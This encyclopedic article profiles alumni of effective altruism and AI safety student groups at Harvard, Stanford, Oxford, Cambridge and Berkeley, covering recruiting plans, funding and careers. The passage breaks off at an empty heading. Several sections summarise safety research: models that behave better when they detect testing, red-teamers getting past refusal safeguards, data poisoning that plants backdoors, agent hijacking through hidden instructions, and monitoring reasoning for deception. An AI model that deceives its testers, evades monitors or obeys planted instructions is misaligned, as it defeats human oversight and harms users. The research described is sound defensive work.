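# Alumni of the Harvard, Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley effective altruism and AI safety student groups

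## The student groups and their case for recruiting

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and act on the best ways to do good with their money and careers. AI safety is technical and political work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that guide how people build and use AI.

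Students at Harvard, Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and the University of California, Berkeley have run effective altruism clubs for years and AI safety clubs since 2022. Former organizers and members have gone into alignment research, AI companies, government safety institutes, grantmaking and policy. The organizers intended this because they thought that too few people worked on AI safety and that many people at universities could. They published their plans for recruiting some of those people into the field.

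### From EA clubs to AI safety groups

Stanford EA, EA Cambridge, EA Oxford, the Effective Altruists of Berkeley and Harvard's EA club all predated the AI safety groups at their universities. Newcomers usually joined through an introductory fellowship, a term-long reading group with a facilitator, and they arrived with an interest in many different causes. Gabriel Mukobi, who went on to found Stanford's AI safety group, was concerned with animal welfare before he joined Stanford EA. He at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, the Anchorage Daily News reported in July 2023.

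Stanford EA was hosting talks on AI risk by January 2020. Stanford faculty and students then launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which deals with catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, including those caused by AI. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, SERI launched on 15 May 2020 and went on to run a summer research programme for undergraduates, speaker events and a class on preventing human extinction. Stanford students also started MATS, a mentored AI safety research programme that carried SERI's name in its early years and is now independent.

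By the end of 2022, each of the five universities had a student group devoted solely to AI safety. Oxford's students started first, in January. *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group* describes their decision to launch within OxAI, a student AI group, and to keep the new group separate from EA. The safety and governance team left OxAI in summer 2024 to form the independent Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). At Harvard, the undergraduate Alexander (Xander) Davies founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), in spring 2022. The organizers of Stanford EA split off Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) the same spring. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2023) dates its founding to September 2022, and the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, or BASIS (2023), started its reading group that autumn.

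Stanford EA's experience suggested two reasons for a separate AI safety club. In *The Tree of Life*, his 2022 plan for SAIA, Mukobi recalled that some members felt Stanford EA had become a club about AI with no space for other causes. Meanwhile, students the organizers had never met were coming to dinners to hear an AI speaker, and some of them had heard of the EA fellowship and decided not to apply. The Oxford founders found that outreach to people interested in AI drew a much larger technical audience than earlier outreach about EA had, and that interesting people in AI safety without any appeal to EA was "surprisingly easy". One drawback they noticed was that an audience that selects itself for interest in AI is less varied in its thinking.

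The groups at the five universities borrowed freely from one another and used essentially the same method. Mukobi credited Davies and Michael Chen, an organizer at Georgia Tech, for much of his plan. Berkeley's students took the name and many of the materials for their research programme from Stanford's, and BASIS adapted a Harvard syllabus for a policy fellowship in autumn 2025.

### Autumn 2022 at Harvard and MIT

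Before HAIST began, organizers had spent a semester at Harvard handing out *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and running reading groups and weekly dinners. They then wrote individually to the people who had shown interest in AI, requiring only that they be considering a career in alignment. HAIST began with about 15 students, who met for two hours on Monday evenings to eat dinner, read papers and discuss them. They read in silence for roughly half of each meeting, so that everyone had done the reading.

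HAIST and a sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), grew substantially over three months that autumn. The organizers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that over 230 people applied to the joint introductory fellowship, about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending at the time of writing. The 60 included undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

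More than half of those who enrolled dropped out. The organizers said attrition was significantly worse at MIT, where the group had no office, started later in the term and attracted fewer groups of friends. They also blamed the syllabus, because many participants liked interpretability (research into what goes on inside a trained model) best, and it did not come up until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many had left. Some loss is normal in a voluntary course, and a student who learns in week three that the field is not for them has lost very little. Still, the 60 is a better guide to the groups' reach than the 230, although it measures attendance and not how many people went on to careers in the field.

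The teaching took a lot of work, with more than a dozen people each putting in over ten hours a week. The course came from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by the OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo. The organizers extended it to ten weekly two-hour meetings so that participants could do the reading there. All but one of the facilitators had done research on the topic of their group, and most were PhD students. When a reading went poorly with a section that met early in the week, the organizers tried to replace it before the later sections met.

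The organizers advertised on the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, then asked well-placed students to message friends directly, often people they did problem sets with. The organizers gave special attention to participants who were both enthusiastic and technically skilled, and introduced them to professionals.

Much of that happened at two retreats, which 85 people attended. The guests came from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The organizers judged the retreats "unusually impactful" because several participants at each said they were significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. That is weak evidence, since it is easy to state an intention at the end of a weekend away, especially to the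 people who arranged it. The introductions are a more credible benefit, because a student who has spent two days talking with researchers at Anthropic knows whom to write to about an internship.

The research side lagged. A programme that paired 20 students with mentors did not open until late October, and most of the students got little research done that term. One organizer, answering questions from a counterpart at the University of Southern California, guessed that the programme was valuable mostly for what students learned. The organizer had warned students that some of the projects were probably not useful for alignment at all. In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson reported 35 members from Harvard and MIT, with roughly 50 more students in the fellowship. Davies told the paper that with HAIST he was trying to build "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had".

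### The funnel and the tree

HAIST's organizers presented their theory of impact as a funnel meant to produce more safety researchers. It started with introductory reading groups, followed by training in machine learning engineering and then small research projects under an adviser. The organizers wanted to target particular research roles, arguing that these require different skills and credentials and that nobody can train an "amorphous" safety researcher.

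HAIST's most distinctive choice was to present alignment first as an interesting technical problem and to say little about human extinction, both on its website and in its meetings. The organizers hoped this would attract students with a range of motives. They also thought that research experience would give members skill and standing when they looked for jobs, and that working on the problem together was healthier than discussing how frightening it is. The Oxford results lend the approach some support. There, 65 people signed up across 11 reading groups, and 57% of them had STEM backgrounds.

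Mukobi's plan for Stanford has the same shape, but upside down, as a tree. The soil is the talent pool, which is every student SAIA could reach through class announcements and mailing lists, with free food and books at an introductory session. The roots are a reading group, where most people find out whether they want to continue. Those who do, and who look promising to the organizers, become core members. They form the trunk, where weekly coworking sessions, public pledges and regular one-to-one meetings push them towards a job. Mukobi wrote that for core members "we are going to do everything we can" to help them get one. The branches are professionals in the field, including alumni, who mentor the next set of students.

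Mukobi calculated that an organizer with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight, hold five half-hour meetings and run one event. Four such organizers could therefore support 64 newcomers and 20 core members.

Mukobi also listed the assumptions behind the plan. The main ones are that a shortage of talented people holds AI alignment back, that universities contain many students who would suit the work, and that many of those students are doing something else only because nobody has told them about it. The case for recruiting depends most on the third. If able students would have found the field anyway, a group that introduces them to it may do little more than help them find it sooner. He therefore proposed to measure success by counterfactual influence, meaning the number of students who took up alignment work and would not have done so without the group. This is the right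 measure, but it is very hard to observe. The Oxford founders gave a small amount of direct evidence, reporting that at least two participants in a Redwood Research training course that summer had never encountered AI safety or EA before coming to the group's events in the spring.

Another objection is that the field needs a few exceptional people far more than it needs many good ones. Mukobi answered that many exceptional students never hear of alignment and go into finance, technology or consulting, so a group that reaches more students will miss fewer of them. He conceded that this works only if some of these students would never have discovered alignment on their own. He added that governance, operations, security and engineering could use people who are merely good.

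Berkeley's students tried to fill the gap between the reading group and a job. They observed that nearly every group had copied the introductory course, but that students who finished it had no equally standard next step. In spring 2023, BASIS brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants for a term of supervised projects. The mentors chose the participants, accepting 17 of the 34 Berkeley students and 21 of the 62 outsiders who applied. Four of the mentors had themselves come through MATS. The projects led to at least three public write-ups, and a student workshop at a major language-processing conference accepted one of them. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs a similar mentorship scheme, called MARS, alongside a six-week introductory course.

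These plans record what organizers believed in 2022. In June 2023, after a year he thought quite successful, Mukobi added a note that SAIA had diverged significantly from his plan. The Oxford founders withdrew their full document from public view. They said they no longer endorsed everything in the summary and were reconsidering the aim of simply producing more technical safety researchers.

### The risk of training the wrong people

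A few months after HAIST began, its organizers acknowledged that they might introduce AI to students whose later research would lead to harmful systems. They also acknowledged that speeding up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would carry serious risks, and worried that more discussion of such systems at Harvard could have unexpected effects. As a precaution, they aimed engineering training at students who had already finished an introductory course that discussed the dangers.

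That is a weak safeguard. It ensures that trainees have heard the argument, but the organizers can't know what a trainee will do with it at 25. HAIST's pitch adds to the problem, since a student who came for an interesting technical problem may find equally interesting ones in making models more capable. This is why Mukobi wanted to select for altruism and responsibility after the reading group.

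Mukobi also argued that the group would do good on balance even if it produced as many capabilities researchers (people who make AI more powerful) as safety researchers. He reasoned that industry already employs so many capabilities researchers that one more hardly matters, whereas the safety field is small and has easy problems left to solve. This reasoning holds for the average recruit, but it is hard to reconcile with his case for broad outreach, which rests on finding the rare exceptional student. Such a student probably would make a difference in capabilities research.

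OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff came to the retreats, employ safety researchers and also build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. HAIST could therefore count an alumnus who joins either company as the success it hoped for or as the harm it warned about, and the job title alone won't always be enough to tell which.

### The money

In 2023, the Anchorage Daily News reported that undergraduate leaders on a new Open Philanthropy university fellowship could earn as much as $80,000 a year and get $14,500 towards health insurance. Their groups could receive a further $100,000 a year for expenses. By then, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many of them led by students on this fellowship. According to its entry on the EA Forum wiki, SERI had received over $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022. The Survival and Flourishing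 Fund had given it another $125,000, and Effective Altruism Funds had given $60,000.

Open Philanthropy classes such grants as capacity building, its term for work that increases the number and skill of people working on a problem. Good Ventures lists a $227,000 grant for BASIS. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs* records a grant of £164,884 to the Cambridge hub for events, fellowships, retreats and salaries. Berkeley's organizers ran their 2023 research programme without applying for funding, partly because they had heard that similar programmes had failed to get it. As a result, they could not promptly repay students for computing costs.

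Mukobi justified the expense by saying that a few talented people a year would be worth millions of dollars in impact, but he did not show how he reached that figure. Salaries let some students treat organizing as a job, which helps explain how quickly the groups grew. They also gave the people arguing for recruiting a financial stake in it.

Open Philanthropy later closed its university programme and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that supports the groups' organizers. It had already passed its funding of EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy said it still valued the groups as much as before, but organizers had done better with more active support, which Kairos was better placed to give.

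### Who counts as an alumnus

Alumni here are people who founded, organized or belonged to one of these groups, according to a public biography or their own account. Most are easy to identify. Mukobi, who now researches technical AI governance, states on his website that he founded Stanford AI Alignment. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, as a co-founder of the Effective Altruists of Berkeley.

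Attending meetings is not enough to count someone as an alumnus. Kuhan Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that he went to a few Stanford EA meetings early on and then did not get more involved for about three years. He counts only because he later became an organizer. HAIST similarly counted its 35 members separately from the students in its fellowship. A group's own advertising is not enough either. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Membership Application* says past members work at the UK AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, but it gives no names, so it cannot be used to show that any particular person was a member.

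Aric Floyd does not count as an alumnus of Stanford's EA or AI safety groups, although his background looks typical of one. He studied physics at Stanford, taught at the Atlas Fellowship, a selective programme for teenagers interested in global problems, and worked in operations at METR, which evaluates AI models. He also presented *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025), an 80,000 Hours video about a scenario of rapid AI progress. But *Aric Floyd*, METR's staff biography from his time there, lists student government, a cappella and hip-hop dance among his Stanford activities and no EA or AI safety group, and knowing the people who ran one would not make him a member.

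## Alumni of the effective altruism groups, before 2022

Before 2022, students at these universities who worried about AI usually joined the general EA club. Some members turned to AI only years after they left. The people described here all went into AI safety, so their careers are weak evidence of what the average member went on to do.

### Cambridge

Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out what procedures trained neural networks have learned. According to his *About Me*, he graduated in pure mathematics from Cambridge in 2020 and had interned at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading. He told Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that he also spent time with Cambridge's EA group, where he made friends and began to think he might work on the problems its members discussed. Bergal published his account in *The case for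 AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

Nanda nearly took a full-time job at Jane Street. He had planned a master's degree, but the pandemic made that unappealing, so he spent the year after graduation on three AI safety internships. The first was theoretical work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which he now thinks had essentially no impact. The second was at DeepMind, where his research did not matter much either, but he realized that AI safety was a job he could learn. The third, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, was remote, with an eight-hour time difference, and did not suit him. Anthropic then offered him a job studying how language models work internally, under Chris Olah, and he found he was good at it.

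After Anthropic, Nanda worked independently for a time and then joined DeepMind, expecting to do research rather than manage anyone. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recounts that Nanda took over the team when its leader stepped down. He told 80,000 Hours that he had not known whether he would be any good at the job. He also wrote TransformerLens, a software library for examining language models, and has mentored about 50 MATS alumni, according to the programme's *Neel Nanda*.

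His best-known recent argument is about what interpretability research should try to do. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would instead pick problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, favour those where knowledge of a model's internal workings gives it an advantage, and test its progress by experiment.

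In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda illustrated the change with work by Anthropic. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes test results hard to trust. Anthropic's researchers studied this in a version of Claude Sonnet using activation steering, which changes the activity inside a model as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. This simple method worked better than more complex ones. The example supports Nanda's claim that interpretability can be useful long before anyone fully understands a model. It doesn't show that partial understanding will be enough for a system that is actively trying to deceive its testers, the case that worries safety researchers most.

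Other researchers are now more hopeful than Nanda about the original aim. In October 2026, after an audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in such networks are already readable. Nanda replied that this used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

Two of Nanda's co-authors on the December post, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, had left Google DeepMind the month before that exchange. Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, and Engels said that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years, Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026). Nanda stayed, although all three had endorsed the same plan for doing safety work inside an AI company.

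EA Cambridge also taught AI safety to people well outside Cambridge through AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that HAIST later adapted. The group's organizers built on that work to create BlueDot Impact, now a separate nonprofit that runs AI safety courses with funding from Coefficient Giving.

Of about 70 staff at MATS, at least eight mention taking or teaching a BlueDot course in their staff biographies. Several of them had already had long careers. One had spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, and another had designed AI evaluations for large government-funded research programmes. The course began in a student club, but it has since brought in people whom such a club was unlikely to reach.

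### Oxford

Catherine Brewer is a senior program associate in AI governance at Coefficient Giving. Brewer found 80,000 Hours while searching online for careers advice before university, then went to the Oxford EA group's events and helped run its programmes. Friends from the group argued with Brewer about AI safety, and one member suggested applying for a summer fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, since renamed ERA.

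That initiative had close ties to Cambridge's EA club. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee* lists a committee member who mainly ran the initiative but also helped with the club. An Oxford student could therefore first try full-time work on AI through people from the Cambridge group, without knowing anyone at an AI company.

Brewer then did a second fellowship at GovAI, which researches AI governance, and found it more useful than the first, mainly as a chance to meet people in the field and form independent views. While finishing at Oxford, Brewer applied to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and went into grantmaking without an earlier career elsewhere.

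Grantmakers' work is less publicly visible than researchers' work because they mostly judge other people's plans. Bergal writes that Coefficient Giving has three major teams working on AI risk. Her own team, which handles capacity building, has 11 staff, a third of the organization's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That implies the organization has about 33 AI grantmakers in total, so even a fairly junior one has a say in which AI policy organizations can afford to hire.

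Coefficient Giving has therefore hired from the kind of student group it funds. Brewer works on governance, not on the team that funds the groups, so there is no direct conflict of interest. But a funder whose staff once belonged to student groups may be inclined to believe that such groups work.

### Stanford

Kuhan Jeyapragasan took over Stanford EA in about September 2019. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent much of the summer before reading about existential risk and cause prioritisation (comparing problems by how much good a person could do by working on them). He also read other organizers' notes on building a group and talked to people who had run successful groups at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. When term began, he messaged a great many people individually, sent emails and posted on Facebook.

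MATS began within SERI, the Stanford initiative on existential risks. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop worked on several SERI programmes, including hackathons and summer research, before running the first round of MATS. They obtained a grant for the second round. Participants attended a seminar and then did independent research under an experienced mentor. The early mentors included Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Nanda, by then at DeepMind.

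This design suited organizers who were not senior researchers, because the mentors decided what was worth researching. The organizers needed to find promising applicants, match them with mentors and handle the practical arrangements. The design also let mentors take on several junior researchers at a time without hiring them.

MATS is much larger now. Its fellowship lasts ten weeks, with an extension for some fellows, and the autumn 2026 round ran from 28 September to 4 December. Applicants can choose technical research, forecasting, policy, computer security, biosecurity, or founding new organizations. The programme has offices in Berkeley and London and employs research managers to help fellows with their projects.

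Stanford students started MATS, but people from several universities built it up. MATS now lists neither Zhang nor Warlop among its staff. Its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, is a co-founder who did independent alignment research for SERI, but his EA group was at the University of Queensland, where he earned a doctorate in physics. The chief operating officer, Christian Smith, is also a co-founder and studied at Stanford, though his biography lists no student group there.

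Marius Hobbhahn joined MATS in early 2023, after pausing a doctorate in machine learning. While there, he concluded that the biggest danger was an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for this. He founded Apollo Research to build them, and told Bergal that the company "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Bergal admits that she partly cherry-picked her interviewees, so Hobbhahn is an example of what the programme can do rather than a typical participant.

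### Berkeley

Ajeya Cotra studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, where she also taught a course on effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Ajeya Cotra* credits her with founding the Effective Altruists of Berkeley, although Clearer Thinking calls her a co-founder. She joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in July 2016. In early projects that had little to do with AI, she examined whether cage-free housing is better for hens and estimated the social value of building one more home in a city like San Francisco.

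She later worked on forecasting AI's effects and led the organization's technical AI safety programme in 2024. She then moved to METR. According to its page *Ajeya Cotra*, she studies how people might lose control of advanced AI systems and how likely that is.

In her essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026), Cotra discussed her METR colleagues' investigation of Anthropic. They had found that Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. They thought AI doing research work was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra tried to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if this explanation was right.

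Her calculation separates two sources of AI progress. Companies train models with more computing power, and researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total progress, because they have to supply all of the extra. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

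Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula (the Cobb-Douglas function) in which the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff had informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

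The argument depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same two- to threefold improvement would need only about three to five times the labour, before any allowance for harder discoveries. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. She took no part in the METR investigation and did not see the unredacted report, and the redactions removed most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative. Her essay therefore interprets METR's finding carefully but does not independently confirm it. The doubling does not depend on her formula, and she regards it as the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the speed-up causes further speed-ups, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

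Rohin Shah ran EA groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington, according to his EA Forum profile. He did his doctorate at CHAI, where Nanda later interned, and worked on AI systems that can learn to help a user without initially knowing what the user wants. He also wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarized new research for others in the field. He then joined DeepMind, and FAR.AI's *Rohin Shah* lists him as leader of its AGI safety and alignment team.

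In September 2026 Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan published "The case for reasoning transparency" with the DeepMind Institute, a new body that studies the consequences of artificial general intelligence. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or monitoring software can check those steps for signs that the model is planning to deceive someone. This works only while the steps remain readable and at least partly reflect how the model reaches its answer.

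The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026) that Shah and Dragan saw a worrying decline in this kind of transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They argued that competition may weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable and that regulation could help. They also thought companies could keep building more capable models as long as they designed transparency into them from the start.

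Readers have some reason to be wary when two Google employees criticize a product of OpenAI, a competitor, though a rule on readable reasoning would presumably bind Google as well. The assurance that development can continue is more debatable. It is convenient for any AI company, and it depends on whether models can stay transparent as they improve.

The Berkeley club had gone defunct by 2020, after early leaders such as Cotra and Shah had left. Mahendra Prasad, a doctoral student in political science, founded it again that year. He was president through 2021, according to Foresight Institute's *Mahendra Prasad*, and in 2022 joined a panel on effective altruism and political science with the philosophers Peter Singer and Toby Ord.

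### Harvard

At Harvard, interest in AI risk was still small and informal shortly before HAIST began. One student who joined the weekly dining-hall discussions of existential risk told Bergal that seven to ten people came. He and several other Harvard students then entered the AI safety field through HAIST.

### Current posts

The table covers the alumni whose current employer is confirmed by a 2026 source. The exact job titles at Google DeepMind and METR come from undated biographies.

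| Name | Group role | Current post | Date of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neel Nanda | Member, Cambridge EA group | Leader of the mechanistic interpretability team, Google DeepMind | 20 October 2026, IBTimes UK |
| Catherine Brewer | Helped run programmes, Oxford EA group | Senior program associate in AI governance, Coefficient Giving | 2026, Bergal |
| Ajeya Cotra | Founder or co-founder, Effective Altruists of Berkeley | Technical staff, METR | 6 November 2026, Cotra |
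| Rohin Shah | Ran the Berkeley EA group | Leader of the AGI safety and alignment team, Google DeepMind | 17 September 2026, Ifeng |

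## Alumni of the AI safety groups, from 2022

Most of the people in this section went to Harvard. Differences in what the groups publish probably explain this as much as differences in how well their members do. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertises where its past members work but doesn't name them, while Harvard's AISST (2024) published a long review of what its members did over one summer.

That review credits AISST members with more than 24 technical papers and governance works since the start of June 2024. It also covers three papers on MRI scanning and one on chess models that beat the players they learned from, so it is a better guide to who belonged to the group than to how much safety research the group produced.

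### Government

Xander Davies, HAIST's founder, joined the founding team of the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and set up its Safeguards Analysis team, according to OATML's *Xander Davies*. OATML is a machine learning research group at Oxford, where he began a doctorate in 2024. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that he was leading a red team at the institute in May 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

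A red team tests a system's defenses by attacking it. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate programs that screen users' questions and the models' answers. Davies's team looks for ways to get models to answer requests they should refuse, partly with software that sends thousands of automated prompts. It gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. That spring the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

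The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so how much work it takes to break a safeguard matters more than whether an expert can do it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a paper Davies co-wrote, shows how a company could have red-teamers estimate that work, then use the estimate to model how many people with bad intentions would give up. A safeguard that takes an expert six hours to break might take an amateur months, or the amateur might copy the expert's method once it is public.

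Davies and his co-authors also found that safeguards can look much stronger than they are. In a paper on layered defences, they built a pair of filters that stopped every attack in a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. When they then attacked the defences in stages, 71% of the attacks succeeded.

Another of his projects concerned attacks on a model's training data. Researchers from the institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and OATML trained models of different sizes on data that included some malicious documents, to see how many it took to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can use later. About 250 did similar damage at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean that the largest model needed more than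 20 times as many malicious documents as the smallest. The largest had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Leading commercial models are much bigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether 250 would be enough for them.

The institute has no regulatory power to make a company act on any of this, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. Other members of Davies's old group have written about both limits. Carson Ezell is a first author of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which argues that auditors can't determine whether a model is safe from its inputs and outputs alone, and that they also need access to its internals and information about its training. If that is right, researchers who break a safeguard have shown that it has a flaw, but failing to break it is only weak evidence that it works.

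Cole Salvador's report *Certified Safe* went further, proposing that companies get a regulator's permission before they develop or deploy large AI systems. Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government, examined a similar scheme modelled on American drug approval. They thought it might bring benefits but was far from feasible.

Better safeguards might also encourage companies to take more risks. James Lester, who discovered AI safety through Cambridge's EA community and later joined the committee of Oxford's OAISI, studied this possibility on a research fellowship. OAISI's *Current members* describes it as a project on "risk compensation". A company that trusts its safeguards may release more models, or release them more recklessly, and so lose some of the added safety. Davies's work would still be useful in that case, but less so than the number of flaws fixed suggests.

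At least one other AISST member, Benjamin Edelman, went into government. He finished a Harvard doctorate in computer science in 2024 and was about to start a fellowship at the US AI Safety Institute when AISST published its review. He and Davies later co-wrote a study of a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read.

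### AI companies

Sam Marks leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. He took part in MATS's first full-scale round in summer 2022, which had 31 fellows and seven mentors. He then did postdoctoral research on interpretability under David Bau, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*. AISST listed him as a member in 2024, when he was already at Anthropic.

Safety tests usually examine what a model does. Marks's team wants to judge a model by whether the processes behind its behaviour contain anything suspicious, according to MATS's *Samuel Marks*. Suppose two models give the same correct answers, one because the answers are true and the other because it has worked out what the user wants to hear. Tests of their answers can't distinguish them until the truth differs from what the user wants to hear, which may not happen until after release. The team would like to distinguish them sooner, and one of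 its main examples is detecting lies. Some of its methods look inside the model. Others question the model about its thinking and motives, so this kind of oversight still relies partly on what the model says.

It is hard to know when such a method works. A researcher who builds a lie detector for cases where behaviour doesn't reveal lying needs another way to find out which answers were lies.

Board games avoid the problem because researchers know where every piece is, whereas they have no equivalent of the board for honesty. In 2024 Marks and two other AISST members, Logan Smith and Claudio Mayrink Verdun, contributed to a study of models trained to play chess and Othello. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break up a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. The researchers could check whether those features were enough to reconstruct the board.

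Gabriel Wu took over as director of Harvard's group after older organizers graduated. He had attended REMIX, a Redwood Research bootcamp on interpretability, and later worked with the Alignment Research Center, according to Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. He is now an alignment researcher at OpenAI. MATS lists monitoring, deception and interpretability among his research topics.

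While at Harvard, Wu and his deputy, Nikola Jurkovic, surveyed 326 people about AI's influence on undergraduates' studies and career plans. About 40% agreed that the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a similar share expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within 30 years. AISST thought the results could inform policy, but the respondents may not be representative, since students who answer a survey about AI may well be more interested in AI than those who ignore it.

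Naomi Bashkansky was AISST's director of technical programs, helped run its introductory reading group and taught machine learning skills at weekends. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* describes a project she did with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the graduate student Kenneth Li. They measured how well chatbots keep following instructions over time, and could plot the gradual decline. The chatbots gave users no sign that they had begun to ignore instructions.

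Bashkansky worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI for about 18 months. She resigned on 23 July 2026 and joined Conduit the next day as a founding researcher, according to Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*. Conduit is trying to turn brain activity into text without surgery.

CTech's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy* quotes a post in which she predicts that people will soon communicate with AI mainly by thought, and that this will let AI empower people rather than replace them. Even if she is right, a faster way to give a model instructions does not stop the model from drifting away from them, which is the problem she measured at Harvard. Conduit is therefore better described as an AI-related company than as an AI safety organization.

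### Research nonprofits

Adam Kaufman joined HAIST's reading group when he arrived at Harvard. He met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at one of the group's retreats and then did MATS at Redwood. He took time off from his degree and has worked there since, now as a member of technical staff.

Redwood trained several Harvard students, including Kaufman, Wu and Max Nadeau. Nadeau, now a grantmaker, was a teaching assistant there and then an intern. HAIST could introduce students to the field in weekly meetings, but it couldn't offer them months of full-time research under experienced supervisors.

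Jurkovic, Wu's deputy, interned at METR in 2024. He worked on tests of general autonomous capabilities, meaning what a model can do on its own, and METR published a summary of the work that August. He is not in the table below because the internship does not establish where he works in late 2026.

Romeo Dean led a weekly technical reading group and an introductory fellowship at AISST. He spent six months as an Astra Fellow at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, writing forecasts about the chip industry, government intervention and international coordination. This history comes from *Romeo Dean* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank where he later held a fellowship. MATS reports that he now forecasts computing power and security at the AI Futures Project.

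The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, which Dean co-wrote. Such a scenario needs estimates of how many advanced chips the world will produce, who will get them, and how a company will divide them between training models, running experiments and serving customers. The split matters because, as in Cotra's calculation, AI progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' labour, so even very capable automated researchers would have to wait for results if their company had too few chips.

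Security matters to the forecast because a rival could steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Copying a finished model is far easier than building the data centre that trained it, so a country well behind in chips could catch up for a while by theft. A forecast that counted only chips would miss this. Security is probably harder to forecast than chips, because chip makers publish sales figures, while successful spies keep their thefts secret and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences.

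Nick Marsh, who co-founded OAISI at Oxford, took leave from a degree in computer science and philosophy to work with the AI Futures Project after it released *AI 2027*. Marsh had previously worked on interpretability and as a research assistant in an Oxford laboratory. OAISI names Gracie Green as the other co-founder but lists no later position.

Some OAISI organizers were already working in the field as students. Rohan Selva-Radov, then OAISI's president and a second-year undergraduate, was working on AI safety investments at Macroscopic Ventures. Arjun Khandelwal had done contract work for METR by the first year of a degree, developing tests of how well AI does AI research.

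### Policy research

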